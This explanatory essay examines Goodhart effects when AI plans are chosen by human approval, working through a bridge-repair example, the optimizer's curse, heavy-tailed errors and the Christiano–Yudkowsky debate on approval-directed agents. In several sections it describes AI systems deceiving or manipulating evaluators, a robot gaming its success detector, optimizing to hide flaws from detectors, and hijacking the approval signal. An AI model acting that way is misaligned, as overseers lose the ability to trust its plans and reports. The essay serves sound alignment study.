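# Goodhart effects when AI plans are optimized for human approval

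## How a system chooses plans by human approval

An AI system that helps people plan can produce far more plans than anyone has time to read. One approach is to have it search many candidates and show a person the one they are most likely to approve. No plan is carried out until the person approves it. But people sometimes approve bad plans, and a search for approval can end up selecting them. AI safety researchers have debated this problem since the early 2010s. The underlying observation is older and comes from economics, where it is called Goodhart's law.

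### Approval scores and true values

A city engineer asks a planning system for a plan to repair a road bridge with a corroded deck. The system generates candidate plans, and each has two scores from 0 to 100. The approval score A is how highly the engineer rates the plan, or how highly the system predicts she would rate it. The true value V is how good the plan is by the standard she means to apply, which covers safety, cost and the time the road stays closed. The error of a plan is A − V, so a positive error means the plan looks better to her than it is. The system proposes the plan with the highest A.

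The engineer here is the evaluator, meaning the person, group or system whose approval decides whether a plan goes ahead. Some writers call the evaluator the "operator" or "overseer". The engineer never observes V directly. If she could, she would rank the plans by it.

| Repair plan | A | V | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the deck and replace the bearings | 68 | 70 | −2 |
| Replace the whole deck | 75 | 78 | −3 |
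| Wrap the piers in carbon fibre | 66 | 60 | +6 |
| Replace the deck in night-time stages | 76 | 74 | +2 |
| Resurface the deck and reroute the drains | 82 | 35 | +47 |

The plan at the bottom of the table is cheap and reopens the road within two weeks, but its new drains send salty water onto the steel bearings under the deck. The engineer does not check where drains discharge. A kind of flaw that the evaluator does not detect is called a blind spot, and A exceeds V for plans that have one. The system proposes this plan because its score of 82 is the highest, and the city ends up 43 points worse off than if it had replaced the whole deck.

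Let p be the plan with the highest approval score and b the plan that is truly best. Since A(p) is at least A(b), the loss V(b) − V(p) can be no larger than the error of p minus the error of b. In the table, the loss is 43 and the limit is 47 − (−3) = 50. If an engineer overrates every plan by ten points, there is no loss, because the order of the plans stays the same. Loss comes from error that differs from plan to plan, especially a large positive error on a few of them. We therefore can't infer much about the top-scoring plan from knowing that an evaluator is accurate or strict on average.

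### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the thing they want. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. People use proxies because what they want is often too complicated to measure. Approval is also a proxy, since the city wants a sound bridge but goes by the engineer's rating.

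Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3 per cent under some exact definition. Accountants then rearrange balance sheets to meet the definition, and the reserve figure becomes a much poorer guide to whether a bank is stable. This weakening or reversal of the link between a proxy and what it stands for is called a Goodhart effect.

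The popular wording of Goodhart's law is too strong if it is read as having no exceptions. Neth uses the term "proxy failure" only for cases in which true value eventually falls as someone maximizes the proxy, and asks when that happens. In his simplest example, value is the sum of two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. Someone who can measure only happiness and maximizes it ends up near x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss from a starting point of x = 3 and y = 3 (total 6), but a small gain from x = 2 and y = 2 (total 4). The best reachable total is about 6.6.

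The engineer's rating depends on cost, closure time and load capacity, but not on drainage. A plan can therefore gain approval by making drainage worse. How much harm this does depends on how bad drainage can get and how much the rest of the plan improves. Optimizing for approval can leave the city better off than it was, but still far worse off than it could have been.

### Search strength and learned scorers

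If the system had considered only the first three plans in the table, it would have proposed replacing the whole deck, which is the best plan available. With five plans, it proposes the one that ruins the bearings. The engineer has the same standards and the same blind spot in both cases. Only the search strength changed, meaning how far the choice is pushed toward the top approval score. The simplest way to vary search strength is best-of-N, which draws N candidates and takes the one with the highest score. A system can also search without listing candidates. If developers adjust a system in many small steps so that its output scores higher each time, they have in effect selected among many possible outputs, even though the system produces only one plan at the end. Arbital uses the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the tendency of strong optimization to find places where a proxy overstates the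 true value.

The engineer cannot rate ten thousand plans herself. Developers usually deal with this by training a second model, often called a reward model, on human judgements to predict which outputs or plans people prefer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets out a research programme in which a reward model learns from user feedback and an agent then trains to earn high reward from that model.

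A learned scorer adds another source of error. Its predicted rating can differ from a plan's true value because the scorer mispredicts the engineer's rating, the engineer misjudges the plan, or both. In a comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a case of misprediction he had heard about from Chelsea Finn, who works on robot learning. Her group showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognize success, and then trained it to produce what it would recognize as success. The robot placed the block so that it appeared to its cameras to be in the slot, when it was actually some way off. As Christiano recalled, the group fixed the problem by adding information about the positions of the robot's joints.

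Anyone standing next to the robot would have seen where the block was. A final human check is good at catching errors like this, where the scorer wrongly predicts what the person would approve. It would not catch the problem with the drains, because the engineer who reads the final plan has the same blind spot as the engineer whose ratings trained the scorer.

More data may not settle what a scorer has learned. Arbital gives an example in which one user holds up strawberries and other objects in front of a camera while a second user presses a button for each strawberry. "Strawberries" and "things that make the second user press the button" fit these training cases equally well. The difference matters only later, when a system can find ways to get the button pressed without a strawberry.

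### Unseen flaws, selection and deception

The bridge can end up with ruined bearings in several ways, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

A plan can contain an unseen flaw even without a search. A contractor draws up a single plan by hand and overlooks where the drains discharge, and the engineer overlooks it too. This is an ordinary mistake, and the contractor's next plan will probably be free of it.

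Selection makes a rare mistake common among the plans that reach the engineer. Suppose the system generates ten thousand plans, and one in a hundred has the bad drains. Ratings otherwise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, but the bad drains add ten points because they save money and time. The highest-scoring plan will then usually be one of the hundred flawed ones. The program only compares ratings and returns the plan with the highest, and nothing in it represents the engineer's ignorance of drains. Arbital gives the example of a genie that grants a wish badly. The genie need not know what the wisher meant or want to thwart it, because very high scores are more likely to occur where the score is wrong.

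To deceive the engineer, the system would also need information that the drains will destroy the bearings, some model of what she will and will not check, and a process that chooses the plan or its wording because it will mislead her.

Oversights, selection for approval, and deception call for different remedies. A second engineer may well catch what the contractor overlooked. One can also counter selection by weakening the search or improving the scorer, but inspecting the program for bad intent will find nothing because there is none. Evidence that a system does not intend to deceive therefore gives no assurance about the plan it proposes. The engineer often cannot tell from the plan alone whether selection or deception produced it, since the drawings are the same either way.

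### Tool AI and safe plans

Approval looked attractive because it spares people from writing down everything they want in advance. Arbital shows how long that list could get with the task of painting every car on Earth pink. The system must not paint other things pink in case they count as cars. It must not paint cars white and light them with pink lamps, use a poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or run over people who stand between the painter and a car. Similarly, the city engineer would hardly think to specify that the detour must not block the hospital's ambulance entrance, but she would notice a blocked entrance at once on a map.

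Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for AI that only proposes plans and doesn't carry them out. In emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and donor to AI safety work, he described software that works like a route planner (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). It takes a goal, returns instructions for reaching it along with ways to visualize the results, and lets the user add constraints and ask again. Tallinn objected that this arrangement is unstable because someone could connect a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the system and carries out its answers.

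*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's 2012 criticism of a non-profit that studied the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes an "agent" from a "tool". An agent calculates which action would maximize some parameter and then executes it. A tool does the same calculation but summarizes the result for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives that also score well. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. But he saw no reason to expect "intentional trickery" in how it displayed its results, because it has no goal that trickery would serve.

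Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year. He mainly objected that "show the user a plan" sounds safe only when stated in English. A programmer has to give the system a criterion for choosing what to show, and the obvious ones lead to bad results. If the criterion is that the user ends up with accurate beliefs, a confident forecast of death can meet it by driving the patient to a despair that causes the death. If the criterion is that things turn out well, the system may do best by telling the user something false. He also doubted that people could check the more valuable proposals, such as a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer.

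In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong questioned whether people could rely on the system's summary of a plan. Real plans would be long series of small steps, such as funding a laboratory or sending an email, so people would depend on the system's account of where the steps lead. If a summary counts as good when people later agree it was good, a plan to kill everyone under the heading "cure all humans" could rank highest. A commenter replied that Karnofsky had in mind something more transparent and much less powerful than Armstrong assumed, which seems a fair reading of the original proposal.

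Much of this dispute depends on how the tool ranks plans. If the program ranks bridge repair plans by a physical estimate of how the bridge will hold up, the engineer's review is a separate check, and she won't necessarily make the same mistakes as the program. Another commenter on *Tools versus agents* considered a program that ranks bridge plans by what would happen after the operators read the list and picked one. Persuasive wording then counts toward the score. Ranking by predicted approval is similar, and the review adds little because the system has already selected the plan because it expected the plan to pass. Karnofsky's tool ranked plans by physical estimates, but approval still has some influence on the choice whenever the user rejects a plan, changes the parameters and asks again until one looks right.

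In December 2014, Christiano went further and proposed approval-directed agents, which choose each action by predicting how highly an overseer would rate it. Yudkowsky, meanwhile, was working on systems for limited tasks, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines as artificial general intelligences (AIs with broad abilities comparable to a person's) that follow human orders of limited scope and can query their users before and during the work. *Safe plan identification and verification* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes one part of building such a system as an open problem, separate from others such as keeping the system open to correction. The user's examples, answers and instructions must let the system recognize outcomes in which the task is done and generate an acceptable plan for reaching one without bad side effects. The user must also be able to verify, through further questions, that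 the plan is acceptable. For the engineer, verification would require a line of questioning that brings up the drains even though she does not know to ask about them.

In the comments on Arbital's page about task-directed AGI, Christiano argued that errors in predicting people would mostly be harmless, and that a classifier could learn to flag most instructions a person would strongly object to. He granted that "something may go wrong" if the system optimizes its plans to avoid being flagged, but he thought this should never happen. Yudkowsky later wrote that he expected much the same trouble with an approval-directed design, because optimization elsewhere in the system would search for a case in which a person mistakenly says yes to something extreme.

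## Why searching hard for approved plans finds evaluators' mistakes

Pessimists about plan approval argue that a search for plans an engineer will rate highly does not encounter her errors at random, and that the harder it searches, the more of them it finds. This would apply even to a careful engineer who errs only now and then, although she seems to benefit from seeing more candidates because the best of many plans should be better than the best of a few. Their argument starts from a result in decision analysis that holds even if she has no blind spots.

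### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the engineer's ratings are unbiased, so that she overrates some plans and underrates others but is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the plan she rates highest still tends to be worth less than she thinks, because choosing the top-rated plan favours plans she has overrated.

Their simplest example has three options, all truly worth zero, and estimates that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

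Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The same result follows from the limit on the city's loss in the bridge example. The loss from choosing the top-rated plan p over the truly best plan b is at most the error of p minus the error of b. That loss can't be negative, so the error of p is at least as large as the error of b. Which plan is truly best does not depend on the engineer's ratings, so if she is unbiased, her error on b averages zero. Her error on the plan she picks must therefore average zero or more.

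Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. When Smith and Winkler spread the true values of three options to −1, 0 and +1 and kept the same noise, the best option had the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time. They first reported an expected disappointment of 0.22 for this case, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised it to 0.54 to fix a simulation error. Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. Suppose two equally good options have estimates that are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the chooser picks it. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the disappointment averages zero.

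None of this makes choosing the top-rated plan a mistake. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is in the forecast. Someone who takes the winning estimate at face value will be too optimistic about the result, but choosing that plan may still be the best decision available. Smith and Winkler's result is therefore not enough to show that approval is a bad way to choose plans.

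### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky, who coined the term Goodhart's Curse, reached the stronger claim by combining the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. Smith and Winkler's estimates are noisy measurements of what the chooser wants. A proxy can also be consistently wrong in particular cases, however carefully it is measured. A strong search tends to find those cases, even if the AI isn't malicious.

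The effect is strongest where the evaluator knows least. In one of his examples, five actions are each worth $10, with estimates that are off by about $2, and five others each lose $20, with estimates that are off by about $100. None of the estimates is biased, but one of the losing actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten because their estimates vary so much more. Similarly, suppose an engineer has rated hundreds of deck replacements but only two carbon-fibre wraps. If the system offers her many designs of both kinds, the ones she rates highest will mostly be wraps, because she can't judge them well.

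### Two worked cases

How much damage the search does depends on what the errors look like, and two cases with quite similar ratings come out very differently.

In the first case, noisy ratings, each plan's true value V and the engineer's error are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. Her rating A is their sum. Since value and error contribute equally to the spread of A, a plan's expected value is half its rating. The highest-rated of 100 plans has, on average, an A of about 3.5 and a V of about 1.8. The highest-rated of 10,000 has an A of about 5.4 and a V of about 2.7. With the larger search, she overrates the chosen plan by about 2.7 instead of 1.8, but the city gets a better bridge.

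The second case, the hidden flaw, is the same as the first except that one plan in 10,000 has the drains that ruin the bearings. These drains raise a plan's rating by five standard deviations on average. The plan she ends up with is flawed about 1 per cent of the time with 100 candidates, a little under 60 per cent with 10,000, and over 99 per cent with 100,000.

| Plans compared | Noisy ratings: A of the chosen plan | Noisy ratings: V of the chosen plan | Hidden flaw: chance that the chosen plan is flawed |
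|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | a little under 60% |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | over 99% |

If a ruined bridge counts as a V of −100, the expected value of the chosen plan peaks at about 1.1, when the system compares about 30 plans. It falls to about 0.8 at 100 plans and about −57 at 10,000. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall when they optimized against learned reward models.

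An audit would probably miss the difference between the two cases. An inspector who checks 100 random plans against an expert's verdicts has a 99% chance of finding no flawed plan, and the engineer's ratings will then look as good as they do under plain noise.

### Correcting the ratings

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to treat each estimate as uncertain, combine it with a prior using Bayes' rule, and choose the option with the highest corrected value. The prior is a view, held before seeing the estimates, of how good such options tend to be and how noisy the estimates are. In the noisy-ratings case, the correction halves every rating, so the order of the plans stays the same but the engineer's forecast is no longer inflated.

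Correcting for noise can change which option is chosen when some ratings are noisier than others. One commenter on the post gave an example with ten boxes of coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents and the estimate's noise level. The first box was marked 50, with almost no noise. The other nine each held 45 coins, but large random errors made their estimates range from 36 to 60. Someone who looks only at the estimates takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, while someone who accounts for the noise takes the box marked 50.

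Other commenters asked where the prior comes from, as Ben-Haim does in his notes. Yudkowsky sharpens this objection in his reply to Smith and Winkler. He argues that their method removes the optimizer's curse if the prior and noise levels are right, but that a search over a very wide space will find the places where these are wrong.

Suppose the engineer assumes that all her errors are ordinary noise and corrects for them by halving every rating. The flawed plan still comes out on top. Suppose instead she knows that one plan in 10,000 has a ruinous flaw she can't see, and that such flaws add about five standard deviations to her rating. By Bayes' rule, a plan rated five standard deviations above average then has about a 96 per cent chance of being flawed. She should prefer plans rated about three standard deviations above average, and expect a loss from those above roughly 3.6. She can work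 this out without knowing that the flaw involves drains, but she needs to know how common her blind spots are and how much they raise her ratings, which she can't learn from her own record of approvals. If she estimates those numbers badly, she can still end up choosing a flawed plan.

Yudkowsky also considered leaving the correction to the AI, which would treat human reactions as evidence about what people value and stay cautious where it is unsure. He imagines programmers who define human values by some formula about human brains. While the system knows little about brains, it learns from people's objections, such as a warning not to kill the housecat. Once it scans a brain, its uncertainty is gone. If the formula is subtly wrong and is maximized by feeding people heroin, shouts of "stop" no longer give the system any information. Its caution protects people only while it is unsure about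 the things the programmers got wrong.

### Light and heavy tails

Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse. He knew of cases where it does little harm. For example, if A and V follow a joint bell curve with a positive correlation and only A is visible, picking the highest A is the best available way to get a high V. He also noticed that a system that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness might fill the world with worthless microscopic smiley faces, but a system that maximized happiness would also produce more smiles than usual. His tentative explanation for this asymmetry was that the proxy has many peaks, and the one that coincides with real value isn't the highest.

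*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a partial answer for the case where A is the sum of V and an independent error X. The answer depends on the tails of the distributions of V and X, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A bell curve has a light tail. Of the draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred are at least five above it. With a heavy tail, the higher the threshold a draw has passed, the more likely it is to also pass one that is a fixed amount higher.

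Suppose a plan has a rating of 6, and its value V and the rating error X both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one. The rating could come from a value of 3 and an error of 3, or from no value and an error of 6. The even split is about 8,000 times as probable, because extreme values of either component are so rare. Highly rated plans therefore tend to have some of both, and selecting harder for high ratings brings more value.

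Suppose instead that V and X have heavy tails, with a density proportional to e^(−√|x|), and the rating is 100. An even split is then about sixty times less probable than all 100 coming from one source. A very high rating is nearly all value or nearly all error, and if the error has the heavier tail, it is nearly always error. The result is roughly that if X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected V of plans rated above a threshold falls back to that of a random plan as the threshold rises. If the tail of X is lighter than exponential, as when X is normally distributed or bounded, expected V keeps growing, whatever the tail of V.

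"Catastrophic" in the title means only that selection fails to improve the plan's value. As long as error and value are independent, the selected plan is on average no worse than a random one. The hidden flaw is disastrous because it breaks that independence, since the same drains raise the rating and destroy the bearings. If the drains raised the rating just as much but did no harm, a search through a million plans would find about a hundred with the drains and pick the highest-rated of those. The city would get a decent bridge with a V of about 1.8, but it could have got the same V by searching a hundred ordinary plans, with far less computing.

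Independence is a strong assumption. Neth reports a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about trade-offs between good features. If every good feature uses up limited resources and the proxy omits some of these features, maximizing the proxy drives the omitted ones to their lowest possible level. The result can still be the best one available. In Neth's counterexample, two features, x and y, can total at most 5, and the true value is x + 2y. Maximizing y alone also maximizes the true value, because each unit of y adds twice as much value as a unit of x. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that the theorem's premise rules out plans that are better in every respect. Real searches do find such plans, and finding them is much of the reason to search.

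When an engineer rates bridge plans on a form that stops at 100 points, the cap limits her rating but not her error, which is the rating minus the plan's true value. If the true value has no floor, because the bridge might fall while a bus is on it, then a plan she rates 90 can have an error of any size. The dangerous errors come from terrible plans that look normal to her.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on later theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which show that the effect of optimization depends on the tails of the goal and the error. When the goal has a heavier tail than the error, optimization stays useful. As the error's tail thickens, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options fades to zero and then turns negative, so further optimization does harm, in some cases without limit. The proofs cover particular families of distributions.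 Maier and colleagues argue that because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know the error's tail, and so nobody can find in advance the point at which optimization turns harmful. They conclude that harmful optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Not knowing the tail isn't itself a reason to expect a heavy one, and they support that step only with the informal argument that complex human preferences leave many dimensions in which the error can grow. Their claim that the turning point can't be found in advance is better supported, since in the hidden-flaw case the engineer could not have learned from a hundred random plans to stop at thirty.

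### Four ways approval comes apart from quality

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart effects, all of which can affect the same bridge. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more precisely.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the case where ratings are noisy. Selecting for a high rating also selects for overestimates, and this happens with any imperfect measure. Garrabrant considers it the mildest of the four types and advises picking the top-rated plan anyway but expecting less from it than its rating suggests. A second rating whose errors are independent of the engineer's would give a forecast of the chosen plan's value that isn't inflated by the selection.

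*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions. In one, a simplified model can fit ordinary cases well and extreme ones badly, as when someone fits a straight line to a stretch of a curve. In the other, the relation itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The engineer learned to judge plans drawn up by contractors, who generally know where drains should go. In those plans, "cheap and quick, with sound load figures" was a good sign. The system's top plan lies far outside that experience, and its hidden flaw is an extremal Goodhart effect.

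*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. Careful human engineers write long appendices of calculations, so a long appendix in a human plan is a sign of careful work. A system that adds one to every plan raises its ratings without designing more carefully. Choosing among existing human plans would not cause this problem, because the long appendices would still come from careful people. It arises when a system generates new plans to win approval.

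In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with its own aims knows what the measure is and arranges for plans that serve those aims to score well. A coatings manufacturer might fill the trade press with flattering test results, knowing that planning systems read it and that the engineer trusts it. The agent may also be the planning system itself, if it has its own goals and can tell which plans will pass. That is deception, and it could harm the city in addition to the other three kinds of Goodhart effect.

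The variants differ in how they respond to more search. Regressional error grows slowly, and more search still yields a net gain. Extremal effects may not appear until the search reaches plans where the relation between approval and quality breaks down, and then they can quickly dominate. Causal and adversarial effects depend less on the number of plans than on how much the system, or someone behind it, can influence the rating. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to calling the problem of approval-seeking AI "Goodhart" at all.

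### An evaluator who reads the plan

Unlike a pedometer, which can miscount steps but can't be persuaded, the engineer rates a plan by reading it, and its wording affects what she believes. The plan's designer can therefore raise her rating either by changing what the city will build or by changing how she thinks about it. Adding a reassuring paragraph requires no extra concrete or steel, so a search for plans she will approve will readily find ones that include it.

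Yudkowsky made an extreme version of this point in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal by default. He wrote that a reward signal from people does not reliably show whether an action was good, because a system can also get a high reward by deceiving the people, corrupting them, or replacing them with something else that sends the reward. A system that optimized the signal strongly enough would find these strategies even if it had learned exactly the goal its makers trained it on.

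Human raters make regular errors that a short description can capture. These are worse for a learned scorer than random errors, which average out with more data. A scorer that predicts people's ratings well must also predict their systematic mistakes, so it will give high scores to plans that trigger those mistakes. If engineers everywhere overrate bridge repair plans that reopen the road quickly, a more accurate model of their ratings makes it easier to find plans that exploit this bias. Training on ten times as many ratings makes the scorer better at predicting what engineers will approve, but no better at judging the repair itself.

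The claim is strong, but the size of the damage is an empirical question. It depends on the worst mistake an evaluator can be persuaded to make, and on whether a search would reach that mistake before finding a plan that is both good and convincing. Persuasion also helps good plans, since a clear explanation makes it easier for the engineer to recognize a sound design.

### Whether people can judge the outputs

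Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, has argued that examining an AI's outputs more carefully isn't enough when the stakes are highest. He considers three kinds of reasons people might have for believing, just before they launch a very capable AI, that it will do good. They might judge its outputs, understand its internal reasoning, or rely on its record on similar tasks. He thinks all three fail for a plan powerful enough to end the period in which any AI developer could cause a catastrophe.

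He gives two reasons for giving up on output evaluation. The first is that people can't work out what such a plan would do. His example is a long string of bits that decodes to a description of DNA strands, which are supposed to code for a protein factory, which is supposed to build a more general factory. A reviewer could hardly confirm that the plan does this and nothing else. The second is that a real plan branches. "Build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results, then design the machine" leaves the important decisions for later. A reviewer who approves it is trusting how the system will reason once the results are in, so she would need to understand that reasoning, not just judge outputs.

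Yudkowsky makes a similar case in his list. People ask an AI system for plans because it knows things they don't. If they could foresee every effect of a plan before carrying it out, he argues, the system would be much weaker than they are in that field, and they would gain little from its plans. If they can't, their approval doesn't establish that the plan is safe.

The dilemma doesn't always hold, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. A program can check a mathematical proof line by line even if nobody could have found it. The city engineer can verify that a staging plan for a deck replacement keeps a lane open, even if she couldn't have thought of that plan herself. Researchers have long disagreed about how far this extends, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* identifies the question as a crux between the alignment researchers John Wentworth on one side and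 Paul Christiano and Jan Leike on the other. The post models an attempt to get alignment research out of an untrusted AI as drawing random documents and keeping those that people rate highly. This produces useful research if judging proposals is much easier than writing good ones, and otherwise it doesn't. In terms of the tail result, the method works if human errors in rating the proposals have light tails.

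The post describes its model as rough, since training an AI is not the same as filtering random documents. Ambitious plans probably vary more in both their effects and their ratings, so value and error won't be independent. Sometimes this helps, since a proof is both a good output and an easy one to check. Soares's argument concerns only plans on which everything depends, and it relies on his stated assumption that an early and very capable AI could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If no plan is that powerful, people can try plans at a small scale, watch what happens and reverse the bad ones. This mostly works for bridges, but ruined bearings may take years to show, and by then the city may have approved the same drains for forty bridges.

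### Repairing only the flaws that people see

When the engineer rejects a plan, developers adjust the system to produce fewer plans like it. Over many rounds, rejections become rare. This is progress, but the remaining flaws are increasingly ones the engineer misses.

Suppose that out of every thousand plans, 100 send the detour past the hospital and block its ambulance entrance, which the engineer notices on the map. Another 10 have the bad drains, which she misses. Her rejections give the developers 100 examples of the blocked entrance to learn from and none of the bad drains. If they fix the first flaw perfectly, only 10 flawed plans are left, so her city is much safer. But she would approve all 10, whereas before the repair she caught 100 of the 110 flawed plans, so she can't learn anything about the remaining flaws from her clean record of approvals.

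The repair may also hide some flaws instead of fixing them. A plan can stop drawing rejections because the detour has moved, or because the new map leaves out the hospital's side streets. Both changes earn the same approval, so adjusting the system by approval alone favours both. Suppose that 90 of 100 repairs fix the plan and the other 10 only remove the entrance from the map. Her rejections fall to zero, but the number of hidden flaws doubles from 10 to 20. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to tools that detect bad intentions inside an AI. He wrote in the MIRI list that optimizing against such a detector partly produces fewer bad thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

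The share of repairs that are genuine depends on which is easier to find, a way to remove the flaw or a way to hide it. Where hiding a flaw takes more work than removing it, most repairs will be genuine. In the drains example, evaluators never reject the flawed plans, so nothing prompts a repair, and these plans stay rare only because the system seldom produces them. Searching harder makes the system find them more often. Yudkowsky favours work on "mild optimization", meaning systems that stop well short of the maximum, partly for this reason.

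He also warned that problems may stay hidden while a system is weak and appear only once it is stronger. In the hidden-flaw case, this can happen just by comparing more plans, even if the system's intelligence stays the same. A team that compares a hundred candidates for each job has about a 60 per cent chance of finishing fifty jobs without building the bad drains. If it then compares 100,000 candidates on the next job because of that record, the plan it approves will almost certainly include them.

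## The case for approving single actions with stronger evaluators

Christiano accepts that optimizing for an evaluator's approval finds her mistakes, but he thinks people can keep the damage small. He proposes that she judge one action at a time instead of a whole future, with help from AI systems about as capable as the one she is judging.

### Approval-directed agents

An approval-directed agent estimates how highly the evaluator would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent takes whatever action it expects to bring about a certain outcome. In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed agent plays the move the evaluator would think best after long thought, even if the agent can see that the move loses.

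In a more concrete version of the proposal, the agent takes most actions without asking anyone. Occasionally it sends the evaluator a description of an action, and she scores it from −1 to 1 with help from other AI systems. Developers train the agent to choose the action she would score highest if she reviewed it.

The agent's choice can depend on how the evaluator uses the rating scale. Christiano gives the example of an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that the evaluator knows whether it will hold. If she always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01, so the agent drives. Suppose instead that she rates staying off at 0.999 when the bridge is sound, because a detour adds only a few minutes. Staying off then has an expected rating of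 about 0.999, so the agent takes the detour.

Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to "fail gracefully", becoming useless rather than hostile if developers set it up slightly wrong. A goal-directed agent with slightly the wrong goal has a reason to hide this from people who would correct it. An apathetic evaluator who only skims an approval-directed agent's proposals would get a lackadaisical agent, and she would soon notice. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he applies the same reasoning to an agent that considers taking apart its user's brain to learn what she values. The agent needs no great insight to predict that she would rate this badly. It will also shut down if she rates shutting down more highly than staying on, even if it thinks it could serve her better by staying on.

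The argument works better for gross errors like these than for blind spots. An evaluator who skims proposals gets a lackadaisical agent only if lackadaisical work looks best on a skim. With a strong search, the highest-rated proposal could be a polished plan with the bad drains. Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's optimism about robustness, and Christiano noted on Arbital that the objection concerned the generalizations a predictor of human judgements would form.

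Approval also limits what the agent can achieve. The agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the evaluator, so its decisions can't be better than those of the weaker of the two. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a podcast interview, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up much of what the AI could do. He proposes strengthening the agent and the evaluator together. People start with a weak agent and a human evaluator, use the agent to help build a better evaluator, and only then train a stronger agent.

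### Four answers to the problem of maximizing approval

In Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, Christiano granted that approval and good consequences are especially likely to diverge at the extremes. The top-rated action may be one the evaluator misunderstands, or one presented with an argument that exploits human fallibility. In an extreme case, viewing the proposal could compromise her computer and hand over control of the approval signal. He wrote that an approval-maximizer actively seeks out such failures, but gave four reasons why he was much less worried than this might suggest.

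The evaluator approves actions instead of outcomes. A system that searches all possible futures for the one that best fits some description of a good bridge has many ways to satisfy the description without producing a good bridge. A system that searches for a single action the evaluator would approve can go wrong only through problems such as misunderstandings and attacks on her, which Christiano considers much easier to address. And the system has an incentive to manipulate her only when she sees its proposals. A description that would manipulate its reader may have no effect if the agent carries out the action without showing her the description.

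The bad drains aren't harmless in that way, because the misunderstood action is what ruins the bearings. How much it helps to approve single actions also depends on how big the actions are. Turner objects that the space of three-paragraph proposals is already rich enough to include manipulative ones. If a writer had ten plausible choices for each of 300 words, there would be 10³⁰⁰ such proposals. Smaller actions leave less room for manipulation, but the evaluator needs more foresight to judge them. "Order 40 metres of drainpipe" contains no persuasive prose, but it gives the engineer little idea of where the water will end up.

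Christiano's second reason is that the evaluator can call on other AI systems as capable as the one that made the proposal. They can point out possible misunderstandings and find the strongest objections, or she can moderate an argument between two agents with rival proposals. Of his answers, this is the most likely to prevent the damage to the bridge. An assistant that earns approval for good objections has an incentive to mention that salty water will run onto the bearings, and the engineer can then check the drawings herself. But the assistants also want her approval, so a persuasive false objection gets as much approval as a true one unless she can tell them apart. Experiments on debate and AI critics give some evidence on how often people can do that.

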